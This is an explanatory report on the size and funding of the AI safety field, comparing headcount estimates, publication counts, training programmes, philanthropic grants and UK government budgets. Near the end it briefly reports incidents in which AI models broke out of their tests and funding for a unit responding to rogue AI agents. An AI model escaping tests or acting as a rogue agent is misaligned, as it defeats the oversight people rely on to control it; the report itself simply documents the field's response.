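# The size and funding of the AI safety field, and how much a small community can achieve

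## What is being counted when people measure the AI safety field?

AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from the technology, while the industry that builds it spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guesses that the people whose job is to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would make them a few hundred. The two figures measure different groups. Olson worked from a rough estimate of how the AI companies staff their safety roles, while 80,000 Hours estimated everyone who focuses on those risks, whoever employs them.

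Most of the work is either technical AI safety or AI governance. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on testing whether they do. It includes examining a model's internals to find out how it reaches its answers (interpretability) and attacking a model to find out what it can be made to do (red-teaming). AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that guide how AI is developed and used. It appears in some counts as "non-technical" safety.

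The organised field began with a few small institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field's ideas to these two men and its technical programme to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which turned a philosophical worry about superintelligence into five engineering problems. The first large grants came around 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, distributed money from Elon Musk to academic researchers. Since then, much of the field's staff and money has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

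Even so, the subject stayed marginal for years. As late as 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* opened by saying that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. *Existential risk* is the field's term for the danger of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Public attention came with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the research literature followed a little later. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of papers at ten leading conferences, found that safety research rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024.

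### Three boundaries

The narrowest way to measure the field is to count the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. This is easy, since it only takes a list of organisations and the names on their websites. Several early estimates relied on a list of this kind, AI Watch, a website that Issa Rice developed to track people and organisations in the AI safety community. Rice describes a listing as "mostly a sociological indication" that a person or group belongs to the community and claims to work on the problem, not a judgement on whether they make AI any safer.

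Counting by label produces errors in both directions. It includes an events manager at a safety non-profit but misses a computer scientist who works full-time on the same problems in an ordinary university department. 80,000 Hours suspects that counts of self-described safety organisations are too low because they miss such researchers. Labels also change: the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025, so a count strictly by name would have dropped both that year.

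A middle boundary includes the self-described organisations and people who do the same work elsewhere: safety teams at frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), academics, and staff of government institutes. This requires judgements about individuals, which quickly become awkward. Benjamin Hilton's early estimate for 80,000 Hours, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), included researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety or on governance. It left out people still training for such jobs, and engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers might use but that mainly serve other purposes. In an online discussion of an earlier version, Hilton added that he did not count the time he had spent writing about AI risk.

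Hilton counted people at a wide range of employers, but only if their work was aimed at existential risk from AI. He excluded research on other harms from AI, even where it might help reduce existential risk indirectly. Another analyst could use the same list of employers, include work on any severe harm, and arrive at a noticeably larger field. Any count therefore depends on at least two choices, which employers to include and which purposes qualify, and people who publish totals often explain only one of them.

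The broadest definitions of the field include everyone who works on the reliability, fairness, security or ethics of AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University found no accepted definition of AI safety research, so it wrote one that it could apply to papers in bulk. Under this definition, AI safety research aims to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. Analysts labelled papers by hand, and ETO trained a classifier on their labels. ETO counts work on bias, on explaining a model's decisions and on keeping a model accurate when the data shift, but not most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a survey of 210 test sets, uses a broader definition that covers any effort to reduce harm from AI, including work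 on privacy.

These choices reflect a dispute over whether existential risk should define the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed the mostly peer-reviewed literature and found a great deal of concrete safety work on present-day systems. They argue that tying the field to existential risk excludes researchers who come to safety from other angles, and makes people who doubt that risk more resistant to safety measures in general. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also opposes creating a separate discipline for existential risks, under any name. Silva and Oduro argue more harshly that the narrow definition determines whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose as mere bias, and that harm to Black communities is consistently counted as mere bias.

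Silva and Oduro use the narrow definition they object to for their own count, though, because they say it now governs what AI companies treat as a safety problem. They also concede that some of their findings follow from the definition, since they instructed their classifier to file most work on social bias under ethics. Hilton, by contrast, defended a strict definition, saying that much research on non-existential harms does little about existential ones. A total that includes people working on other dangers doesn't help someone who wants to know how many people work on a particular one.

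For a question about severe harm from advanced AI, the middle boundary seems the most useful. The wide one also includes AI ethics, a research community with its own history. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community or the other. I would not rely much on that figure if the gap were smaller, because the same data put about half of the researchers with two or more papers in a "mixed" class, as their work matched search terms from both lists.

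Where researchers draw the boundary of the field also changes the totals, even when they count the same papers. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified papers from many of the same conferences. The two teams largely agreed on what counts as ethics but disagreed on safety, because Roytburg and Miller included work on robustness and explainability that Silva and Oduro put in a separate category.

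Whether the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank to which ETO belongs, counts as part of the AI safety field depends on the method of counting. A count based on organisations' names leaves it out. A count based on grants may include the whole centre, because CSET has received over $100 million, according to the news site Semafor, from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A count of individual staff would include a few people, such as those who wrote CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. Much of CSET's output would probably not count under ETO's definition, which excludes most public policy research as well as studies of AI safety research, including ETO's own measurements of the field.

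### Units for people and money

People can be counted by headcount, which is the number of individuals, or in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time for a year, or several part-timers whose hours add up to that. Five professors who each spend one day a week on AI safety count as five people by headcount but one FTE, so a field with many part-time academics looks much bigger by headcount.

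Counts in both units depend on whether support staff are included. Hilton put managers, operations staff and similar workers in a separate group of "complementary roles". Including them would have roughly tripled his total, though he was very unsure how many there were. He also warned that AI Watch might list some people twice and still include others who had left the field.

The first thing to check about a funding figure is whether it measures commitments, which donors have promised, often over several years, or disbursements, which they have paid out. If a foundation announces $50 million over five years, the field can spend perhaps $10 million of it this year. An analyst who records the full sum in the year of the announcement will see a false boom and collapse. CSET's $100 million is likewise a running total, so it is a poor guide to funding in any single year.

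Wealth also has to be counted separately from annual giving, because wealth is a stock, an amount held at one moment, and giving is a flow, an amount per year. A donor with $10 billion in shares who gives away 3% a year supplies $300 million a year. If the share price halves, the same 3% is $150 million, and if the donor decides to stop giving, they supply nothing. Comparing a donor's fortune with an industry's yearly spending therefore makes the donor look far more powerful than they are in any given year.

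Funding totals can also count the same money more than once. If a large foundation gives $10 million to a smaller fund, which passes it on to a research group, the grants reported by the two funders add up to $20 million. Including the research group's income brings the total to $30 million, for $10 million worth of research. Counting the money only once, either when the first funder gives it or when someone spends it on the work, avoids this.

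A subtler error is to divide total charitable grants by a headcount that includes company staff. AI companies pay their safety teams out of their own funds, so grant totals leave out those salaries and the result understates funding per researcher.

### Neglectedness and counterfactual impact

People in the field care about these totals largely because they bear on neglectedness, which means how few resources a problem receives relative to its importance. 80,000 Hours holds that the risks from AI are grave and that few people work on them, and infers that each additional person can make a bigger difference than they would on a more crowded problem. The charity advises people to take up this work, so it has a stake in the conclusion, which is a reason to check whom it counts as working on AI safety.

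A strict count gives a fair picture of how neglected the gravest risks are if ordinary AI research hardly helps with them, as Hilton thought was true of much of it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggests more overlap, since most work that might bear on existential safety also bears on smaller problems, and researchers therefore tend to explain it by its everyday uses. If so, sorting papers by title and abstract, as Silva and Oduro did, will miss some relevant work, and a strict count will make the problem look more neglected than it is.

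Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the people or money in question. If a researcher takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the counterfactual impact is close to zero, apart from whatever the other candidate does instead. A grant that replaces another donor's money has little impact on the group that receives it, although it frees the other donor to fund something else. Campaigners may work hard for a safety law and change nothing if parliament would have passed it anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so claims about counterfactual impact rest on comparison and judgement and are much harder to check than a headcount.

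## How many people work on AI safety?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by Stephen McAleese, is the most detailed count so far. It estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The 2022 post it updates estimated 400. McAleese compiled the count alone in a spreadsheet, and readers who work at the listed organisations have since pointed out both overcounts and undercounts. The number of people who do safety work, regardless of employer, is probably higher, perhaps two or three times as high.

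### The estimates of 2022

Hilton estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worldwide worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. Around two-thirds of them did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, policy research or advocacy. The estimate was rough, with a 90% confidence interval of about 100 to 1,500 people.

Much of the uncertainty came from AI Watch, the database behind the estimate. Rice had no end date for 6,172 of the 9,061 positions in a copy that runs to early 2024. A missing date could mean that the person still held the job or that nobody had noticed them leave. Some readers found 300 surprisingly low, given that effective altruists had ranked the problem among their top priorities for most of a decade. Hilton answered that his definition was strict and that the field had barely existed ten years earlier.

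McAleese's estimate for 2022, 300 technical and 100 non-technical, falls well inside Hilton's interval. When a forum user asked about the old total of 400 in March 2024, McAleese replied that the number of technical researchers grew by 28% a year in his model. He also suspected that safety work in universities had grown faster than the new organisations linked to effective altruism, in which case the true number could be much higher. His 2025 count doesn't show whether he was right, since it too starts from a list of organisations.

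### McAleese's count of 2025

McAleese looked for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He then checked team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications himself and estimated each organisation's FTEs, calling each figure "an intuitive guess".

His technical list has 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 active FTEs. He first published a total of 620, then corrected it after a reader noticed that Apart Research was listed twice. The non-technical list has 49 organisations and 500 FTEs. More than half of the technical groups have five people or fewer. The largest is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, with 50 FTEs, and Anthropic is next with 40.

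McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical numbers for 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year. A straight line fitted the non-technical numbers well, and he gives their growth as about 30% a year. That figure can only be an average, because linear growth adds the same number of people every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

His published totals imply much faster growth of about 40% a year, from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. The 21% figure excludes non-technical work, which explains some of the difference, but the bigger problem is that McAleese changed how he reconstructs earlier years. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from one person to its current size, whereas in 2025 he assumed that each had always been its current size. A group founded in 2015 that now has ten staff therefore counts as one person in 2015 under the old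 method and ten under the new one. The 2025 lists are also longer, partly because they add organisations that already existed in 2022.

Both changes raise the numbers for past years, and a higher starting point means slower growth. His 2025 tables give each organisation's founding year, so it is possible to add up everyone he would now place in 2022:

| | 2022, as first published | 2022, from the 2025 tables | 2025 | Yearly growth from the first column | Yearly growth from the second column |
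|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 386 | 604 | 26% | 16% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 294 | 489 | 70% | 18% |
| Both | 400 | 680 | 1,093 | 40% | 17% |

(The non-technical table lists 45 organisations and 489 FTEs, slightly fewer than McAleese's final total.)

By the new method, the field has grown by only 17% a year since 2022. That is almost certainly too low, because the total rises only when somebody founds an organisation. Even if Anthropic's safety teams had tripled in those three years, the calculated rate would be the same. The 40% figure is probably too high, because it compares a long list with a short one. The true rate is likely somewhere in between, but the data don't allow a more exact estimate.

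McAleese accepts part of this criticism. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI, while McAleese's model gives about 50 for that year. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. In the model, for example, Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers from 2010, the year it was founded.

The longer list also makes it harder to assess the only forecast that can be checked. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, a fifth below the 604 he later counted. Some of the gap comes from people who already worked at organisations missing from the earlier list, rather than from faster growth than expected.

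### Who is missing, and who shouldn't be there

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, and so had missed academics who don't use the AI safety label, as well as many Chinese groups. The researcher estimated that the centre had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, while McAleese had listed 10.

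McAleese agreed that his total is a proxy. He gave the example of a researcher who thinks of themselves as working on language models and divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. His count leaves that person out, even though some of their work is on safety.

Publication data also suggest that McAleese's lists undercount researchers in China. ETO's *AI safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, ranks Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences second and third in the world, with 588 and 494 articles. Neither appears by name on McAleese's lists, where the only Chinese university group is Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. ETO defines safety far more broadly than McAleese does, so the article counts don't show how many researchers the lists miss, but a total of 10 technical FTEs at Chinese universities is hard to believe.

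Some of the errors are overcounts. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge has 25 FTEs on the non-technical list, but a member of its staff thought that only about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The rest is ethics and humanities research. The same person expected similar overcounts at other institutes with a broad focus, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. McAleese said he had tried to guess what fraction of each institute's staff worked on safety, and conceded that he may have guessed too high.

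Another reader tried to estimate the net error from McAleese's revisions. Each time he updates his data, the numbers for past years go up. If this is because he keeps discovering people who had already been in the field for years, he is presumably missing some now, and judging by past revisions, the reader thought the undercount might be 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that his new treatment of founding years explains some of the revision. This weakens the argument, since that change raises past totals even if nobody was overlooked. The argument still partly holds because the lists did get longer, and a third reader thought that dozens of organisations were still missing.

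### Safety staff at the AI companies

Safety staff at AI companies are the hardest part of the field to count from outside. McAleese estimates 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus 10 people working on governance at Google DeepMind and 10 at OpenAI. He included only teams whose research agendas and published work showed him that they worked full time on safety or interpretability. When readers said these numbers looked small, he acknowledged that he might be underestimating companies that had grown so quickly, and that he would miss staff who work on safety only some of the time.

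Olson used a different method in March 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI had declined to tell her how many safety staff they employed, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to work it out. Her column, which appeared in the Indian newspaper Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that 373 of more than 11,000 employees, a little over 3%, worked full time on safety. Glass.ai attributed 119 of them to Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure.

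Much of the difference comes from what the two were looking for. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for anyone whose work might make AI safer for its users, including people who keep systems secure and people who try to stop chatbots from triggering psychosis in users. To be generous to the companies, it also included staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in schemes that reward outsiders for finding bugs, and safety fellows on temporary contracts. Some of these people would not count as working on severe harm from advanced AI.

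Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the figures were too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. The objection is hard to weigh because the companies know the real numbers and have an interest in high ones, but refused to give Olson any. It may still be correct, since an engineer who spends most of the week making a model refuse dangerous requests could easily work on a product team and have a title that doesn't mention safety.

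Replacing the 105 people McAleese found at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Glass.ai's 373 raises his total for the field from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400. The new total leaves out most universities and any company, beyond the four, that McAleese did not list.

### Estimates in the thousands

People who know the field well tend to give higher numbers than people who make lists. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, told a reader he was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, but not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He thought many other serious risks from AI got less attention. 80,000 Hours itself gives a figure of a few thousand people across the most important risks.

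The two estimates come from the same small circle, so they don't count as independent. Todd based his on his knowledge of the organisations and didn't describe a calculation. He mentioned that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, but these weren't yet public when he wrote. No count of the whole field seems to have appeared in 2026 either. Olson's count covers four companies, and the other new data are about papers and trainees.

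### What publications suggest

Papers offer a check that doesn't depend on knowing which organisations exist. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. Its authors had a language model read each title and abstract and sort the papers into categories, with separate ones for fairness and for reliability. They found 2,328 papers on safety, and its share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. (The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.)

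A search of these papers' full texts for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders found such links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 from 2026. The search missed an estimated tenth of the affiliations, far too few to explain the drop. This suggests that most of the growth in published safety research comes from people outside the organisations that McAleese and others track, as he suspected in 2024.

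A survey of conference papers also misses the reports, preprints and blog posts in which safety organisations publish much of their work. The survey includes only nine papers from eight years on AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Yet McAleese lists Redwood Research, with ten people, under that heading.

ETO's figures cover far more research and use a much wider definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024, and its safety page lists 11,829 articles by American authors. That is 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts medical uses of AI at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly a tenth of AI research. This implies about 2 million AI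 articles overall and a safety share of nearly 3%. These estimates are rough because they are based on rounded numbers. ETO also improved its underlying data between the two editions, so the change from 2% to 3% may not reflect any real growth.

The wide definition gives a smaller share (3%) than the narrower one (8%) because the two shares have different denominators. ETO compares safety with all AI research in English, including thousands of papers that apply AI to medicine or farming, while the three conferences mostly accept research on machine learning itself. ETO's classifier is also imperfect, since the simple rules that produced its training labels only had to be right 74% of the time. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the data also leave out unpublished company research and nearly everything written only in Chinese.

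### People in training

Training programmes may soon change the numbers more than any correction to the lists. A field-builder who reviewed hiring across AI safety in April 2026 expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships that year, roughly twice the size of the whole field in McAleese's count. In these fellowships, which are usually full time, newcomers carry out a project under an experienced researcher. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Another 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for governance work and produce perhaps several hundred graduates a year. All these figures come from research that the field-builder had not yet published, so nobody else has been able to check them.

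It is less clear how many of the fellows stay. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded organisations. Chris Clay collected results from several technical and governance programmes and also arrived at about 80%, but he listed several reasons not to trust the figure. MATS is prestigious and can choose from a very strong pool, so its alumni probably find jobs more easily than most. Short and remote programmes may do considerably worse.

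It is doubtful that 80% of the 2026 fellows will end up in permanent safety jobs. That would add 1,600 to 2,000 new people in a single year, more than McAleese's estimate for the entire field in 2025, and employers mostly want experienced staff. Some fellows probably complete two or three programmes and are counted each time. Others may be academics or company researchers who were already doing safety work. "Working on AI safety" can presumably also mean doing a doctorate or another fellowship.

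Fellows also add much less to an FTE count than to a headcount. If the average programme lasted three months, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would add 500 to 625 FTEs over the year.

### A range for each boundary

The AI safety field had roughly 750 to 1,200 FTEs in late 2025 if it is defined most narrowly, as organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. The lower figure is McAleese's total minus the companies, the government bodies and the broadest institutes. The higher figure adds an allowance for the dozens of small groups he may have missed.

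The middle boundary, which includes everyone whose main work is preventing severe harm from advanced AI, probably contains between 1,500 and 4,000 people. Combining McAleese's lists with Glass.ai's company estimate gives nearly 1,400. Another 804 conference papers from 2026 had no link to a known safety organisation. Adding one full-time researcher for each of those papers brings the total to about 2,200, and adding two brings it to about 3,000. These totals could easily be too high, because some researchers will have written several of the papers and others work on safety for only a few weeks a year. But they also leave out company staff whom Glass.ai failed to find and Chinese researchers who publish elsewhere. A figure of 2,000 to 3,000 seems most likely, which agrees with Todd and 80,000 Hours.

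Nobody has published a headcount for the broadest definition of the field, which includes work on reliability, fairness and ethics. ETO's count of 56,000 articles over six years averages more than 9,000 a year, and recent years are well above that average. Most articles have several authors, so the number of people who contribute in a given year is probably in the tens of thousands. Many of them write about safety only once, so the number who work on it full time is much smaller.

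## How much money goes to AI safety, and who gives it?

Foundations and private donors gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025, and they may commit around $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals cover 13 main funders. The 2026 total relies heavily on plans and guesses, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of it. Governments and AI companies also pay for safety work, but the companies disclose very little about what they spend.

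### From 2014 to the collapse of FTX

In 2014, nearly all AI safety work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which together spent $1.75 million. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), first published on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, gives that figure along with totals of $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016. It forecasts $10.5 million for 2017.

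These figures estimate spending, not grants. The analyst added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked on existential risk from machine superintelligence, and tried to count money in the year when the work took place. For example, the Future of Life Institute awarded its first grants in 2015, but the analyst assumed that researchers spent none of the money that year and 37% of it in 2016. The analyst also assumed that each researcher at a company cost $300,000, including overheads and computing. Someone who left a poorly paid non-profit job for OpenAI could therefore raise the field's estimated spending without doing more research.

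Later estimates mostly added up grants. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) drew on the databases of the largest funds. For 2023, it lists $46 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. SFF's main donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The three add up to about $80 million, or slightly less without double counting, because Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million that year.

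McAleese left most smaller donors out of his yearly totals, along with a cryptocurrency gift of $665 million that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. The gift was far larger than the main funds' combined giving in any of those years, but the institute has released the money slowly. Its grants to other organisations totalled only $7 million in 2025.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, was briefly one of the field's largest backers. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. McAleese estimates that about $32 million went to AI safety by August, including $5 million for Elicit, a research assistant tool, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University.

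The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), the staff wrote that the fund would be unable to honour "many committed grants". The bankruptcy process also required many recipients to return donations made after 11 August.

The Future Fund granted about $100 million across all its causes, and roughly a third of that went to AI safety. If the fund had given $1 billion a year in the same proportions, AI safety would have received over $300 million a year, about four times what the three main funds gave in 2023. That money was never secure, because it depended on the fortune of one company's founder, but people had begun to hire and plan expecting it.

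### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Most of the growth since then has come from Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than McAleese's $336 million total for all the AI safety grants Open Philanthropy had made since 2017.

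The increase from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 is partly due to a change of method. McAleese searched a public database for AI safety grants, whereas Coefficient Giving counted its own commitments, including some it has never published. The later increases are more reliable because they come from a single source.

Much of the new money goes out in very large grants. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new AI alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It is giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI and pandemics, date from 2026.

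The head of this work says Coefficient Giving is hurrying because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because organisations need time to grow before they can make good use of any money new donors bring. It has therefore simplified its approvals, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving says its work is limited mainly by staff time, not money.

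### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most complete list of funders. Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects in public, and it updates the list regularly. The figures below are from the 1 November 2026 edition.

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries. At Lightcone Commons, several donors consult the same group of evaluators about applications. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) makes quick grants, and BlueDot Impact is a training organisation that began making grants on a large scale in 2026. The GTR AI Safety Fund distributes money from the German investor Jan Beckers.

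| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 (expected), $ million | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give, to all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | A plan in a job advertisement |
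| SFF | 35 | 64 | Results of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | Private communication with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Ten months of grants, extended to the full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 | A yearly share of a pledge of €50 million |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Ten months of donations, extended to the full year |
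| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | What remained in the Long-Term Future Fund, which it replaced |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

### What is wrong with the totals

Manifund doesn't publish a total, and it warns that some money appears in more than one row. For example, BlueDot received a three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. Most of the $4 million in the last row is money that the old Long-Term Future Fund is passing on through Lightcone Commons, so it appears twice. The rows for BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund add up to only $23 million for 2026, so deleting all three would hardly change the result. Overlaps among the larger funders could matter more. Moskovitz, for instance, now also gives through SFF, and it isn't clear whether Coefficient Giving includes those gifts in its $1 billion.

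Commitments that last several years cause a larger distortion. If Redwood Research and Epoch AI spend their grants evenly, they will use only about $58 million of the combined $138 million in the first year, but Coefficient Giving's 2026 total presumably includes the full amount. The OpenAI Foundation's figures have the same problem. By late September it had approved over $750 million in grants across all its programmes but had paid out less than $200 million. The estimates for 2014 to 2017 counted money when researchers used it, so plotting them alongside the 2026 figure would exaggerate the growth in actual work.

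Public grant lists leave out a lot of funding. Manifund added up the published grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds and got $409 million for 2025. The grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Tsimerman's institute don't appear on those lists. Together, the two lists show about $287 million for 2026 so far, less than Coefficient Giving committed in August alone. The lists also change retroactively, and one fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks.

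Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is $351 million, lower than Manifund's $409 million because it covers fewer kinds of grant. It is described as covering technical safety, security and field-building, but it may not include policy work. Comparing Manifund's figure with the forecast of $1 billion therefore understates how fast Coefficient Giving is growing.

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least reliable of the large figures in the table. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience" and that more would follow. By November it had not published a list of those grants. The programme also covers biological and cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people, so some of the money will go to work that most people in AI safety would not count as part of their field.

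Manifund's estimate for Longview changed a lot within a few months. In the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Manifund estimated about $350 million for the year by doubling the six-month increase in the total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million to $266 million. By November it was using $200 million, a target from Longview's hiring materials. Other forecasts turned out too low. SFF had planned to give $20 to $40 million in 2026 and has already recommended more than $63 million, while the first round of Lightcone Commons grew from about $20 million to about $45 million.

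The remaining 2026 figures also need some discounting. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit and covers animal welfare as well as AI. Astralis had "mobilised" $60 million by August, which may mean raised rather than granted. Planned grants may also never be made. The Navigation Fund, the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign of the money.

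If the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it has described and Astralis only the $60 million it had mobilised by August, the 2026 total falls to about $1.7 billion. The amount organisations can spend during the year is smaller still. If half of Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments are for later years, and half of its 2025 commitments were for 2026, organisations would have roughly $1.4 billion to spend. The true split could be quite different, but $1 billion to $1.5 billion seems more realistic than $1.85 billion.

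Adding the small donors missing from the table probably wouldn't change this much. Manifund also maintains a database called Trace. *Announcing Trace* reports that it covered more than 700 funders when it launched in August 2026. By November it had recorded $3.5 billion in AI safety grants going back to 2007. But Trace isn't an independent check on the totals, because it includes Manifund's own guesses for funders that don't report their grants, and an AI system assigned most of the labels that determine which grants count as AI safety.

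### Government money

The UK's AI Security Institute has a larger budget than any private funder in the table had in 2025, except Coefficient Giving. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (about $88 million and $80 million at the October 2026 exchange rate). McAleese listed the institute with 50 technical staff, which would mean more than £1.3 million per person. Either he missed many of its employees or the institute spends heavily on computing and grants to others.

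AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, after several incidents in which AI models broke out of their tests. AFP doesn't say what period the money covers. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's yearly budget by two-thirds.

The promise was part of a much larger package, worth around £600 million according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Only part of that sum is funding for AI safety. The largest share goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists further items, including £154 million for cyber defence. Another item, £40 million for a unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving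 rogue AI agents, clearly belongs to AI safety.

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports more than £27 million in funding for about 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences are also backers, so this money overlaps with the table of private funders and with AI companies' spending.

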